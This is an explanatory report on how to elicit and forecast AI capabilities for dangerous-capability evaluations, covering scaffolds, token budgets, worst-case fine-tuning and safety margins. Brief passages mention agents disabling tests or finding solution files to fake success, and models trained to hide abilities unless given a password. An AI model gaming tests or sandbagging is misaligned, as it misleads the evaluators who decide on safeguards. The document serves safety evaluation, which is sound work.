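The tools should match those an attacker would have, including web access. Testing without a browser is simpler, because the agent may find the answers online, but it only represents an attacker with no internet connection. Wallace and colleagues gave their agent a browser and a terminal with security software. They had another model list every website that contained solutions to the test challenges, and blocked those sites. They also blocked any page that contained a challenge's flag or, in most cases, its name. They saw no cheating through the browser.

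### Which failures to repair

Even with a good scaffold, a model fails some tasks, and testers have to decide which failures reflect the limits of its ability. METR separates failures by how easily someone else could fix them.

| Type of failure | Examples | What testers should do |
|---|---|---|
| Spurious | The model refuses; the scaffold cuts off the instructions; the agent submits unchecked work with plenty of budget left | Repair it, even during the final test, or count the run as a success |
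| Trade-off | The agent checks every step and runs out of tokens; the browser misreads certain websites | Repair the most important cases on practice tasks, or treat it as spurious |
| Real | The model misunderstands a difficult technical idea; it can't use information from earlier in the task | Try to repair it on practice tasks, but let it stand in the final test |

Counting a failed run as a success lets testers estimate what another team could achieve after a small repair, without making every repair first. METR asks testers to explain each failed run in writing so that an outsider can check these decisions. Testers' choices about which runs to exclude or repeat should never lower the total score.

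When METR published the guidelines, it had not carried out a full evaluation by this method, and it described them as informed guesses. Which failures count as real can also change as scaffolds improve. METR lists trouble with information from earlier in a task as a real failure, but later scaffolds have reduced it with summaries, resets and logs. METR also says that a real failure may come from a scaffold that is not sophisticated enough. The list of real failures is therefore a good place to look for later capability gains.

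### How much run-time compute to allow

Until late 2025, extra tokens rarely changed the results of cybersecurity tests, because agents lost track of their work or failed to recover from mistakes. UK AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* reports that recent models made productive use of budgets 10 to 50 times larger than usual, while older models gained less. UK AISI allowed up to 50 million tokens per attempt, and its partner Irregular, an AI security company, allowed 1,000 rounds of action.

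About 8% of UK AISI's tasks were solved only when the token budget rose from 10 million to 50 million. The success rate rose by roughly the same number of percentage points each time the budget doubled. UK AISI warns that a model scoring 5% with 2 million tokens might reach 30% with 50 million, which could take it past a capability threshold.

These runs cost around $10 on average at the 50-million-token limit, and none cost more than $60. At that average, five attempts at each of 71 tasks would cost about $3,550, a small sum for a company that trains such models. Irregular's hardest challenges cost nearly $100 per run. Costs grow mainly because testers need many tasks and several attempts at each.

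UK AISI adds that it ran too few attempts to measure success rates precisely and can't fully separate the scaffold's effect from the model's. It also cites METR results suggesting that the gains may not extend to all software engineering.

Some tests use a low budget on purpose. To track progress over time, UK AISI allows only 2.5 million tokens per task when it estimates the length of cybersecurity tasks that models can complete. *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* states that this cap and UK AISI's simple scaffold understate what models can do. Without the cap, models succeed so often that UK AISI can't calculate the length. Even with the cap, Claude Mythos Preview solved the six longest tasks on every attempt. GPT-5.5 did so on five of them, and solved the sixth every time once UK AISI removed the cap.

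An assessor who judged risk from tests capped at 2.5 million tokens would badly underestimate the best models. UK AISI estimates that the length of tasks these models can complete rises from about 2 hours at that budget to about 14 hours at 50 million tokens. The 14-hour figure is uncertain because the longest task in the suite takes an expert only 12 hours. The upward trend in task length over the past year is also about 60% steeper at the larger budget.

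Longer attacks need even larger token budgets. UK AISI's cyber ranges are simulated company networks, without active defenders, in which the agent starts with access and must work through a chain of steps. One of them, The Last Ones, has 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. No model completed it with a budget below 30 million tokens. UK AISI ran the range with up to 100 million tokens and expects performance to keep improving beyond that, especially for recent models. A later checkpoint of Mythos Preview completed the range in six of ten attempts, and GPT-5.5 completed it in three of ten.

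McFadyen and colleagues found more mixed results over the same range. Three of five models were still improving at 100 million tokens. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had levelled off, probably because it could get no further, and Mythos Preview had levelled off after completing most of the steps.

The table shows how much average scores rose on the study's five benchmarks outside cybersecurity when the budget increased from what published tests usually allow to what the study allowed. Where published budgets vary, the table uses the largest.

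| Benchmark | Usual budget (tokens) | Budget in the study | Gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (research-level mathematics) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert knowledge) | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 |
| TerminalBench (command-line work) | 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software repair) | 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 |
| HealthBench (medical conversations) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 |

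Tokens can still matter on the two software benchmarks, despite the small gains. The usual budgets there are already large, and UK AISI reported a gain of about 25% on these benchmarks at lower budgets, between 1 million and 10 million tokens. The FrontierMath figure is imprecise because the study used only 12 problems and the gain varied widely between models.

In cybersecurity, too, the effect of a larger budget depends on the task. *Beyond Success Rate* (2026) reports that larger budgets raised success on Cybench, a set of attack challenges, but did not meaningfully improve results on a benchmark of defensive investigations. Claude Opus 4.8 scored highest on the defensive benchmark and cost less than some models that scored lower.

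### One long attempt or several short ones

Testers can use a budget for one long attempt or divide it among several. McFadyen and colleagues compared a single run with ten runs of a tenth the length, and counted a task as solved if any of the ten succeeded. Dividing the budget raised the score on Humanity's Last Exam from 41.7% to 60.6%, but on FrontierMath only from 62.5% to 65.3%. The higher figures assume that the user has a way to identify a correct answer among the ten.

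Newer models benefited less from splitting the budget across several attempts. On FrontierMath, GPT-5.2, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 all did worse with ten short attempts than with one long one. A test that allows many short attempts can therefore underestimate the models that most need careful assessment. Testers should try both one long attempt and many short ones. They should also report the single-attempt figure for attacks that permit only one real attempt.

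### Why a curve says more than a score

A capability curve shows the success rate at every token budget up to the largest tested. Testers can produce it from the same runs that give a single score at the largest budget. They record how many tokens each run had used when it succeeded, then count the successes that came before any chosen limit. This assumes that an agent with a smaller budget would work the same way, which may not hold if the scaffold shows it how many tokens remain.

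The left end of the curve shows what someone with little money could do, and the right end shows what a well-funded group could do. A single score gives only one point on the curve. When token prices fall, people with the same budget move right along it.

A curve can also show why a model scores differently in two scaffolds. In *Benchmarks as Software* (2026), OpenAI models score much higher on Terminal-Bench in Codex than in a simpler scaffold, Terminus-2, at the default time limit. Most of the gap disappears with a longer limit. Codex's advantage is mainly speed, so an assessor concerned with a patient attacker could use either scaffold.

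McFadyen and colleagues measure how fast a curve is still rising when the test ends by comparing the score at the full budget B with the score at half of it:

g = (score at B − score at B/2) / log₁₀(2)

This gives g, the gain in percentage points per tenfold increase in tokens. If a model scores 60% at 25 million tokens and 61.5% at 50 million, g is about 5. The study treats a curve as having nearly levelled off if g is below 1. By that rule, all ten models tested on UK AISI's shorter cybersecurity tasks were still improving at 50 million tokens.

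The rule is strict. With 71 tasks and five runs of each, two more successes in the second half of the budget would put g at 1.9. Assessors should therefore consider the size of the slope as well as whether it passes the cut-off.

Testers can choose a token budget in advance based on how long the task takes a person. UK AISI found that the tokens an agent needs grow roughly in proportion to human working time, in both cybersecurity and software engineering. A task that takes a person a minute needs thousands of tokens, an hour-long task needs millions, and a week of work needs billions. The variation around this trend is large, but the trend shows that a cap of a few million tokens is too low to test an agent on a week-long project.

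Irregular proposes another guide, the cost per success, which is the total cost of all attempts divided by the number that succeed. If 20 attempts produce one success at $2 per attempt, five at $5 and six at $10, the cost per success is $40, $20 and about $33 respectively. The $5 budget is the most economical for an attacker with many possible targets. But an attacker who badly wants a particular target would pay for the $10 budget, so tests should also include budgets above the one with the lowest cost per success.

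### Agents that stop early

A large budget has no effect if the agent doesn't use it. In a 2026 experiment, Claude Opus 4.6 had to write a prompt that would make a smaller model write poems that a hidden judge would score highly. The agent could have the judge score a limited number of sample poems. As that limit rose, the agent used a smaller share of it.

Telling the agent to continue did not solve the problem. When the scaffold responded to each submission by telling the agent to work harder, the agent said in 13 of 15 runs that it had run out of ideas or could not improve further. On average, more than half the budget was left. When the agent had to spend 95% of the budget before it could finish, it used up the rest by rescoring old prompts.

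Context resets worked better. Each time the agent tried to submit, the scaffold started a new copy with a summary and the saved files. The prompt also included general advice on searching and a statement that high scores were possible. Together, the resets and the prompt roughly doubled the final score. The prompt may have given the agent an unfair advantage, since people working on an unsolved problem don't know that a good solution exists. The experiment covers only one kind of task.

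McFadyen and colleagues' data contain a similar pattern. When the scaffold gave no feedback, more than 90% of runs on four of the five benchmarks ended because the model kept giving equivalent answers, rather than because it ran out of tokens. Some of those runs had already found the right answer, but in the others a flat curve shows only that this agent, in this scaffold, had stopped trying anything new. Testers should therefore report how many tokens agents used as well as how many they were allowed.

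### OpenAI's worst-case tests

Wallace and colleagues went further than most developers by playing the attacker. They assumed an attacker with machine learning expertise, suitable data and a computing budget of at least a million dollars, but who couldn't train a model like gpt-oss from scratch. They then trained gpt-oss further with OpenAI's own reinforcement learning software, which rewards a model for successful answers.

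For biology, OpenAI trained gpt-oss to use a web browser and gave it specialist material, including laboratory protocols with errors inserted by another model. The trained model scored one point higher than OpenAI's o3 on one of four internal tests and lower on the other three. It was still worse than human experts at finding faults in protocols. On four tests by SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit, it did about as well as o3 on average. OpenAI had already judged o3 to be below its "High" capability threshold, so the comparison supported the decision to release gpt-oss.

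For cybersecurity, training on 264 capture-the-flag challenges raised performance on professional-level challenges only slightly, within the margin of error, and no model completed a cyber range without hints. Other methods, such as asking the model to choose the best of several possible actions, added at most four percentage points. Wallace and colleagues estimate that gpt-oss would need 367 attempts per challenge to solve 75% of the professional set. Someone searching for flaws in open-source code could make that many attempts, but an attacker on a live network would risk detection.

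The study acknowledges that its scaffolds were simple, with little more than a browser or a terminal. It cites earlier work in which scaffolds that track progress and delegate to sub-agents did better, and says that specialist security software or combining several models might also help.

This caveat matters because the agent failed by misjudging time limits, making formatting errors in tool calls, and abandoning promising approaches too soon. Wallace and colleagues regard these as weaknesses in general ability that further security training was unlikely to fix. Under METR's guidelines, however, several would count as spurious failures or trade-offs, which testers should try to repair. The experiment is therefore good evidence about what fine-tuning adds, but much weaker evidence about scaffolds.

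A better scaffold might also raise o3's scores, so gpt-oss could remain behind o3 while both move closer to the threshold. Anyone can now download gpt-oss and improve the software around it, so Clymer's argument for a fixed deployment doesn't apply to the model.

### Signs of poor elicitation

Apart from a curve that is still rising, the best evidence of weak testing is in the transcripts, which record everything the agent did. METR describes two signs of a spurious failure. The same mistake recurs, usually in the same direction, and an attentive person with no special knowledge of the subject could spot and correct it. For example, the agent may wait for a human to confirm a step or assume that an available tool is missing.

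The pattern of scores can also reveal problems. The success rate should be close to 100% on the easiest tasks and fall towards zero on the hardest. Low scores on easy tasks suggest a fault in the set-up, as do erratic scores on the same task (such as 0, 9, 1, 2, 0 and 8 out of 10) or a new model that follows instructions less reliably than its predecessor. If the model does much better on practice tasks than on the final ones, the testers may have fitted the scaffold too closely to the practice set. NAAIMES also recommends comparing early results with published scores, because a company that runs the model may have configured it badly.

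METR suggests checking the whole procedure on a model trained to hide its abilities unless given a password. If the testers can't recover the hidden performance, they shouldn't trust the procedure to find the limits of a new model.

The clearest sign that a model wasn't tested hard enough is that outsiders quickly beat the reported score, as happened with Claude Opus 4.5 on CORE-Bench. A developer can check for this before release by asking a second team to beat the first team's score, or by offering prizes, as Palisade did.

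Testers should also guard against false successes, such as when an agent finds the solution files or disables a test it was supposed to pass. But a developer has an incentive to dismiss inconvenient successes. METR therefore advises altering and rerunning such a task only if there is a clear bug, or if people now find the task much easier than they did when METR made its human comparison.

### What a negative result can support

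Testing can prove that a model is able to do a task, but a failure shows only that the model couldn't do it under the conditions tested. METR concedes that if another team tried 100 strategies, one of them might produce a large gain within a week. *The Elicitation Game* notes that people have sometimes discovered abilities in models long after release. On this view, no amount of testing can prove that a model lacks a dangerous capability.

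The objection is correct, but assessors can still make a narrower claim. METR asks testers to declare that they know of no easy way to improve the model's performance dramatically, and that another team is unlikely to improve on it much. Others can check this by trying to improve the model's performance themselves. Critics can also challenge Clymer's claim that the testers are at least as able as the likely attackers, by pointing to a skill, tool or budget that the testers lacked.

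If outside teams have repeatedly failed to improve on a developer's scores by more than a few points, its next negative result deserves more confidence than one from a developer that nobody has checked. That record is less reassuring when a new model works differently from earlier ones. Recent models, for example, began to benefit from budgets that had not helped earlier models.

A developer needs more confidence in a release decision it cannot reverse. If it wrongly declares a model safe enough to release but runs the model on its own servers, the mistake may cause harm until someone notices, and the developer can then restrict access. It cannot do this once the weights are public, so a negative test result that justifies hosting a model may not justify publishing its weights.

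## Forecasting how much later scaffolds will add

Testing before release can't measure the gain from scaffolds built later, so assessors have to forecast it. They have little data to base a forecast on, since few researchers have retested an old model with newer scaffolds.

### Gains measured in training compute

If one new tool adds 10 points on a mathematics benchmark and another adds 10 points on a test of general knowledge, it is hard to tell which is the bigger advance. Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, proposed a common unit, the compute-equivalent gain. It is the factor by which a developer would have to increase the computation spent on training to get the same improvement without the tool. The calculation has four steps:

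1. Measure the score p of a model that took an amount of computation C to train.
2. Add the tool or scaffold to the same model and measure the new score, p*.
3. Estimate the training computation C′ that a model would need to reach p* without the addition.
4. Divide C′ by C.

One of their cases is LATS, a scaffold from 2023. At each step it has the model propose several actions, scores them, and explores the most promising ones further. On HumanEval, a set of short programming problems, GPT-3.5 in LATS did better than GPT-4 with a simple prompt. Davidson and colleagues estimate that GPT-4 took about ten times as much compute to train, so the compute-equivalent gain is at least 10. LATS also used about 80 times as much run-time compute as asking the model once.

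Davidson and colleagues had to extrapolate to estimate the gain on questions that require information from several articles. GPT-4 scored 15 points more than GPT-3.5, so they assumed that every tenfold increase in training computation adds 15 points. LATS scored 39 points more than a ReAct scaffold, which under that assumption is equivalent to multiplying training computation by 10^(39/15), or about 400. They call this estimate very uncertain because the assumed trend comes from only two models.

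The gain also varies between tasks. Toolformer, a small model fine-tuned to use a calculator, a search engine and other tools, had a gain of more than 20 on mathematics and factual knowledge. It had no gain on translation, even though one of its tools was a translator. Most of the techniques in the survey had a gain above 5 on at least one benchmark.

These figures are now mainly of historical interest. Davidson and colleagues took them from other people's published results, and the comparisons are often fragile. For example, GPT-3.5 scored 86.9% on HumanEval in LATS, while four papers report scores between 67% and 87% for GPT-4 without a scaffold. If the highest of those scores is used, GPT-3.5 in LATS no longer beats GPT-4.

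Davidson and colleagues acknowledge two deeper problems with the unit. If a larger model would do no better at a task, even a small improvement from a scaffold has an enormous compute-equivalent gain. The gain has no meaning if a model can't do the task at all without tools, which is the case for many agent tasks.

### A forecast of tenfold growth a year

*Forecasting future gains due to post-training enhancements* (Lifland, Becker and Campos, March 2024) used this unit to estimate a trend. The three were working with SaferAI, which develops quantitative risk assessments, and wanted to know how much more could be done over time with a model whose weights had leaked or were public.

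To answer that, a forecaster has to hold the model fixed while the scaffolds improve. The invented scores below show how the resulting gains differ from ordinary progress.

| | Scaffold from 2025 | Scaffold from 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Model from 2025 | 30% | 40% |
| Model from 2026 | 50% | 65% |

Later scaffolds add 10 points to the 2025 model's score. A public leaderboard would show the best score rising from 30% to 65%, but most of that rise comes from the new model.

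Lifland and colleagues collected gains for about 20 techniques published between 2020 and 2023. They lowered many of the values, because researchers tend to report tasks on which their technique works well. They then sorted the techniques into five groups: tools, prompts, scaffolds, ways to choose among several solutions, and better data for fine-tuning. To combine the groups they used

total gain = C₀ × C₁^M × C₂^(M²) × C₃^(M³) × C₄^(M⁴)

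where C₀ is the gain of the strongest group and C₄ that of the weakest. M expresses how well the groups work together. If M is 1, the gains multiply in full, and if M is 0, only the strongest group counts. They set M at 0.6, largely by judgement.

On this basis, the total gain grew about tenfold a year. With M at 0.3 it grew about fourfold, and with M at 0.8 about fortyfold. The choice of M affects the total itself even more than its growth rate. The gains for the five groups in late 2023 were 169, 161, 45, 44 and 16. From these, the formula gives a total of about 45,000 with M at 0.6, 1,200 with M at 0.3 and 2.4 million with M at 0.8.

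Lifland and colleagues ask readers not to take the number too seriously, and say that forecasters need experiments more than further analysis of old papers. They say that growing use of run-time compute over the same years makes their trend too steep, while the many techniques they probably missed make it too shallow, and they guess that these errors roughly cancel. They also meant to count only techniques that use up to 100 times the usual run-time compute, but their list includes LATS at about 160 times and another method at 200 times.

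Growth must also slow eventually for any one model. As they note, no scaffold is likely to make GPT-2, a model from 2019, as good as GPT-4 at competitive programming. Because the forecast includes fine-tuning, it covers more than elicitation headroom.

"Tenfold a year" is therefore a poor input for a current risk assessment. It refers to training computation, so it doesn't mean that a model will succeed ten times as often. Lifland and colleagues themselves recommend that later work forecast raw scores on benchmarks from the relevant domain.

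### Forecasts for low and high elicitation effort

In *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities*, Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues (2025) predicted the raw scores that the best models would achieve on each benchmark with low and with high elicitation effort.

The low-effort data came from 17 models in one simple scaffold, which had a command line, a Python interpreter and a file editor. Each run could use at most 50 messages and 2 million tokens. The high-effort forecast also used the best results on public leaderboards. The method fitted a straight line to predict a model's rating from its release date. The ratings came from Chatbot Arena, a site where people choose the better of two models' answers. An S-shaped curve then converted the rating into a benchmark score. On older data from general benchmarks, the method's typical error for the best models was about 10 percentage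 points.

The table shows their forecasts for January 2026.

| Benchmark | Low effort | High effort | Difference in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified (software repair) | 54% | 87% | 1.74 |
| Cybench (attack challenges) | 55% | 66% | 0.46 |

Pimpale and colleagues expected the best agents to reach 90% on software repair around March 2026 with high effort and in January 2028 with low effort. In that forecast, the extra effort improves scores as much as almost two years of progress in models.

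They think the gap on Cybench is smaller because far fewer people had tried to improve scores there. If so, a small gap between simple and elaborate scaffolds can mean that little effort has gone into improving them, and the later gain could be large. This matters for dangerous capabilities because few people publish scaffolds for them.

Both forecasts pair new models with scaffolds of the same date, so the gap between them mostly reflects how much lower a model scores with a simple scaffold, and is not a gain from later scaffolds. In an example from Pimpale and colleagues, Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved about 33% of the software repair tasks in their scaffold and 62% in the best public one.

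The method also does not account for models learning to use much more run-time compute, so Pimpale and colleagues warned that its forecasts might be too low. There are few leading models to fit a trend to, and some of the periods they tested the method on lasted only two months. January 2026 has passed, so anyone who wants to reuse the method can first check these forecasts against the scores agents reached.

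### How the gains have changed over time

UK AISI has tracked how much scaffolds help on SWE-bench by comparing two trend lines. One shows the strongest model at each date in a basic ReAct scaffold. The other shows the strongest agent, which combines the best model with the best scaffold outsiders had built by then. The gap was widest in late 2024, when the better scaffolds raised the average success rate by almost 40%. Until then, a new model in a basic scaffold had not matched the best agent built on the previous generation of models.

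In UK AISI's most recent tests, from 2025, the two lines had begun to converge. UK AISI can't tell whether this means scaffolds have become less useful, because the benchmark may now be too easy to show a difference, or scaffold developers may not yet have caught up with the newest models.

The gain from a better scaffold can shrink as models improve simply because scores can't exceed 100%. A scaffold that always multiplies the odds of success by four adds 33 percentage points to a model that scores 40% in the basic scaffold, but only 14 to a later model that scores 80%. Testers who want to know whether scaffolds are losing their value should therefore use tasks that the newest models still often fail.

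UK AISI's comparison changes the model and the scaffold together. Ben Sghaier, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Blame the Large Language Model*, kept the model fixed, which is much closer to what a forecaster needs. They ran Qwen3-Next-80B, a model with public weights, in 35 successive releases of Qwen Code, a scaffold designed for Qwen models. They tested each release twice on the same 50 software repair tasks.

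The success rate showed no significant trend. It averaged 30.5% and ranged from 23% to 39%, and one of the earliest releases had the highest score. Token use rose by about 70%, from 391,000 per task in the first nine releases to 668,000 in the latest ones. The instructions at the start of each run grew by 8%, and the agent took 18% more turns. Because the scaffold sends the whole history to the model at every turn, these increases compound.

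This is good evidence that a scaffold can change a great deal without making an old model more capable, but weaker evidence that there was no improvement. The correlation between release order and success was 0.21, and with only 35 releases the 95% interval is about −0.13 to 0.51, so there may have been a moderate upward trend. Every run also stopped after ten minutes, which may have hurt the later releases because they took more turns.

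The result also comes from ordinary product updates over a few months. Developers of a coding product spend time on features such as support for other languages, whereas someone with a single harmful aim would work only on what served that aim. Ben Sghaier and colleagues did find that releases with more new features tended to have higher success rates. In one update, the success rate rose from 26% to 33% while token use more than doubled.

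In their survey of five scaffolds, OpenAI's Codex had 518 releases in 293 days. Any of these releases could raise or lower a particular model's performance, so a forecast should cover the best version available during a period rather than the version on a particular day.

### Gains for weak and strong models

Whether a stronger model gains less from a scaffold depends on the task. In *AI4AI at Test-Time*, Qian, Zhao and colleagues (2026) had strong models write scaffolds for weaker ones. The weaker models then answered 3,900 questions that require keeping track of what other people know, believe or want. While writing a scaffold, the stronger model could see only a separate sample of questions with answers, about 5% of the total.

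Five models each wrote scaffolds for both GPT-5.4-mini and the stronger Gemini 3.5 Flash. With these scaffolds, GPT-5.4-mini's average score rose from 48.8% to 75.0% and Gemini's from 76.1% to 87.1%. The weaker model gained more in percentage points and also in log-odds (1.15 against 0.75), so the 100% ceiling on scores doesn't explain the whole difference.

The scaffolds sometimes made the stronger model, Gemini, worse. Each of the five writers produced scaffolds that lowered Gemini's score on at least one of the four benchmarks, and its score fell in 9 of the 20 combinations of writer and benchmark. GPT-5.4-mini's score never fell. Gemini's drops were mainly on benchmarks where its score was already high, such as one where it scored 98% alone and 96% with scaffolds.

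On the one benchmark where both models started near 50%, GPT-5.4-mini gained 39 points and Gemini gained 42. This suggests that the gain depends more on how well a model already does a particular task than on how strong it is in general. A very strong model could therefore still gain a lot on a task it usually fails.

Qian and colleagues describe a "headroom law", in which the gain rises with the room left for improvement. The correlation is 0.75, but some of it follows from arithmetic, because both quantities are calculated by subtracting the same starting score. If scaffolds brought every model to roughly the same final score, for whatever reason, the correlation would be high. The law also can't hold for every task, since a model that always fails has the most room for improvement but may lack the ability altogether.

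Earlier evidence points in the other direction. Davidson and colleagues note that prompting for step-by-step reasoning helped larger models more, and that small versions of Toolformer struggled to learn to use tools. A model needs some ability before it can benefit from a tool, but the tool adds little once the model does the task well alone. Gains are probably largest between these two points, and a new model can move a task into that range.

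### Scaffolds written by AI

If AI can write good scaffolds, the gain from later scaffolds could come sooner and cost less. Qian and colleagues provide the most favourable evidence. All 57 of the AI attempts to build a scaffold for GPT-5.4-mini raised its score, to 76.3% on average and 91.2% in the best case. With a scaffold designed by people, the model reached 93.9%.

Scaffolds helped more when the model writing them was better at the task. GPT-5.4-mini averaged 71.1% with scaffolds that Claude Opus 4.7 wrote at low reasoning effort, and 85.6% with those it wrote at the highest effort. Testing a scaffold more often on the sample questions made little difference. Scaffolds that GPT-5.4-mini wrote for itself also raised its score by 17 to 22 points. As new models get better at writing scaffolds, they could therefore raise the performance of older models.

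Much of the gain came from code that answered questions without calling the weaker model. In several of the best scaffolds, such code handled more than three quarters of the questions. The newer model that wrote the code had found regular patterns in the benchmark and turned them into rules. This is a real gain for someone who faces many similar tasks, but it is little evidence about tasks without such patterns. It also reflects the ability of the newer model, which a user might be able to use directly.

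Other systems improve a scaffold over many rounds, testing each version and using the results to plan the next change. The one that Barbaste and colleagues cite, mentioned earlier, started with only a command line and reached 71.9% on SWE-bench Verified. The finished scaffold also worked with models from other families. Improving a scaffold for one model may therefore raise the performance of many others, including models whose assessments are already complete.

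Such elaborate searches may not be necessary. *Simple Baselines are Competitive with Code Evolution* (2026) compares them with the much simpler method of having a model write many scaffolds independently. In its scaffold experiment, writing a scaffold cost almost nothing compared with testing it. The whole process can therefore still be expensive, and someone who can't test scaffolds on realistic tasks will struggle to tell good ones from bad.

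That experiment tested each scaffold three times on 30 competition problems. With so few problems and many scaffolds, several points of the best scaffold's score may be due to luck, so a claimed improvement needs a second test on new problems.

*Can LLMs Improve Their Own Harness?*, a study posted in October 2026, included such a test, according to EconoTimes' *AI Models Improved Agent Harnesses but Not Reliably on Unfamiliar Games*. The researchers used ARC-AGI-3, a set of interactive games. They gave each model a minimal scaffold, which the model revised twice using results from five games. They then tested the revised scaffolds on 20 games not used in the revisions.

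The revisions clearly helped on the five practice games. On the other 20, they raised the score by 2.80 points on average, with a 95% interval from a loss of 1.44 points to a gain of 7.35, so the true effect could be zero. The score measures how efficiently the agent plays compared with people. Scaffolds designed by people had reached the maximum score on the public games, so better scaffolds than the revised ones were possible.

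These results are compatible with those of Qian and colleagues, who drew their test questions from the same four benchmarks as the sample, whereas each ARC-AGI-3 game has its own rules. AI-written scaffolds seem to help reliably when the later tasks resemble the ones used for practice. Two rounds of revision is also a small effort, and a determined user could run hundreds.

### Will the gains shrink or grow?

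Some people expect the gains to shrink because developers train models to do what scaffolds used to do, such as planning, checking work and handling long tasks. Parts of older scaffolds then become useless or harmful. The convergence in UK AISI's data fits this view, as do Gemini's losses and Anthropic's experience with context resets. The small differences between good general scaffolds also suggest that the easy improvements are already in common use.

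Others expect the gains to last or grow. Each new model can use tools that its predecessors couldn't, just as recent models began to benefit from token budgets that hadn't helped older ones. Davidson and colleagues made a version of this argument in 2023. They thought that some techniques, such as majority voting, gave one-time gains, but that tools and agent designs had plenty of room to improve. The argument is stronger now that AI can write scaffolds.

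The two views partly concern different quantities. Absorption happens during training, so it reduces what a scaffold adds to the next model. A model already in use has fixed weights and can't absorb anything. It can still gain capabilities when someone writes better software for it, even if every generation needs less scaffolding than the last.

Another reason to expect less improvement in old models is that few people work on them. Developers adapt their scaffolds to the newest models and seldom check whether a change helps a model from the previous year. This effect is weaker for an old model if its weights are public and it has fewer safeguards than its successors, because some users will have a reason to keep improving it.

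The evidence suggests that later scaffolds will add little on tasks that many developers already work on, such as software repair, provided the original test used a good scaffold. This is less certain for specialised tasks. If nobody has yet built a suitable tool or a reliable verifier for a task, the first one could add a great deal, and AI makes it easier to try building one.

### Stating the forecast

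A useful forecast gives a range for one domain and one period, and cites its evidence. The table lists the changes in log-odds from the studies above that used the same model throughout.

| Model and task | Comparison | Scores | Gain in log-odds | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, short programming problems | No scaffold and LATS | 48.1% to 86.9% | 1.97 | Lifland and colleagues |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, software repair | Simple scaffold and best public one | 33% to 62.2% | 1.21 | Pimpale and colleagues |
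| GPT-5.4-mini, questions about beliefs | No scaffold and AI-written ones | 48.8% to 75.0% | 1.15 | Qian and colleagues |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash, questions about beliefs | No scaffold and AI-written ones | 76.1% to 87.1% | 0.75 | Qian and colleagues |
| Qwen3-Next, software repair | Average and best of 35 releases | 30.5% to 39.0% | 0.38 | Ben Sghaier and colleagues |

None of these gains consists only of improvements found after release. The first four are measured from no scaffold or a simple one, so they include improvements that careful testers would have found before release. The last is measured from a full scaffold and is the closest match to a well-tested model, but it uses the best of 35 noisy scores, so it probably overestimates the gain.

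Suppose a model finds 20% of the flaws in a set of test programs, in a good scaffold with a large token budget. The assessor might take 0.4 as the central estimate of the later gain, from the last row, and 1.2 as the upper end, in case someone builds a specialist scaffold that works as well as the best public one did for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The lower end is zero. Converted back from log-odds, the central estimate is 27% and the range is 20% to 45%. The assessor could then write:

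"We expect the best scaffold available to a small criminal group to raise this model's success rate at finding flaws from 20% to about 27% over the next 12 months, with an 80% chance that the rate will be between 20% and 45%. We based the range on two studies of software repair and our own judgement about specialist scaffolds."

The 80% figure is a judgement, since there is no study of how often later gains fall within such a range. Writing it down still lets others challenge it and check it after a year. The forecast must also include the assumed budget, because a fall in token prices adds to the later gain even if nobody improves the scaffold.

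No comparable evidence exists for biology and chemistry, and copying the range from software would hide that. Assessors could ask specialists which missing tools would help most, estimate the effect of each, and label the result as expert judgement.

Developers could get better numbers by retesting their own older models. They would take a model from a year or two ago whose original test set-up they recorded, and first repeat that test to check that the score hasn't changed. Next they would test the model with the best methods that existed at its release, and any improvement over the original score is the testing shortfall. Finally they would test it with today's best scaffolds and tools, and any further improvement is the later gain. Repeating this for several models and domains would produce a range of measured gains without converting anything into training compute. It would also show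 whether the developers' earlier forecasts were too low.

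## Setting a safety margin and deciding when to assess again

A developer can use a forecast of later gain to choose a safety margin, which is how far below a capability threshold it starts treating the model as if it had reached the threshold. It also has to choose when to assess the model again. It has to make both choices together, because the margin must be large enough to last until the next assessment.

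### Calculating the margin and the interval together

The margin must cover what the test missed plus what users could gain before the next assessment. In log-odds,

margin = s + g × t

where s is the testing shortfall, g is the growth per month and t is the number of months until the next assessment.

In an invented example, a developer decides that a model needs stronger safeguards once it succeeds at 50% of a set of attack tasks, which is 0 in log-odds. Its testers estimate a shortfall of 0.3, and the high end of their forecast is growth of 0.125 a month. If they test once a year, the margin is 0.3 + 12 × 0.125, or 1.8. The developer must strengthen the safeguards when the measured log-odds reach −1.8, a score of 14%.

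| Time between assessments | Margin in log-odds | Measured score at which to act |
|---|---|---|
| 12 months | 1.8 | 14% |
| 6 months | 1.05 | 26% |
| 3 months | 0.675 | 34% |
| 1 month | 0.425 | 40% |

Even a developer that tested continuously would have to act at 43%, because the shortfall would remain.

The growth rate matters as much as the interval between tests. The earlier forecast for finding software flaws had a central estimate of 0.4 a year. With yearly tests, that rate would put the threshold for action at 33% instead of 14%. The high end of the forecast is the safer choice if failing to notice a dangerous model would do more harm than adding safeguards too early.

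A developer that already has a score can turn the formula round and calculate how long the result stays valid:

t = (threshold − measured score − s) / g

with the threshold and the score in log-odds. In the example, a score of 20% is good for 8.7 months and a score of 30% for 4.4 months.

These figures hold only if the measured score equals the true success rate. If the model solved 20 of 100 tasks, its true success rate could be as high as about 27% (at 95% confidence), and the result would then be valid for only a little over five months. Even a score of zero leaves less margin than it appears to. If the model failed all 20 of its attempts, the upper limit calculated earlier is 14%, which is just low enough for yearly tests.

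The interval t must last until any new safeguards are working, because users can keep gaining capability while the developer tests and builds. If assessments start every six months, and testing and building safeguards take two more months, t is eight months and the developer must act at 21%.

Testing more often doesn't always allow a smaller margin. In October 2024 Anthropic lengthened the testing interval in its safety policy from three months to six, because teams had been spending their time on frequent tests instead of better ones. Suppose rushing raises the shortfall in the example from 0.3 to 0.8. Quarterly tests would then need a margin of 1.175, more than the 1.05 that careful half-yearly tests need.

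The formula also assumes steady growth, but a new scaffold can bring a sudden jump. If one release could add 0.5 on the day it appears, the margin must be at least 0.8 however often the developer tests, and the trigger for action must be set at 31% or lower. A developer therefore needs to reassess after certain events as well as on fixed dates.

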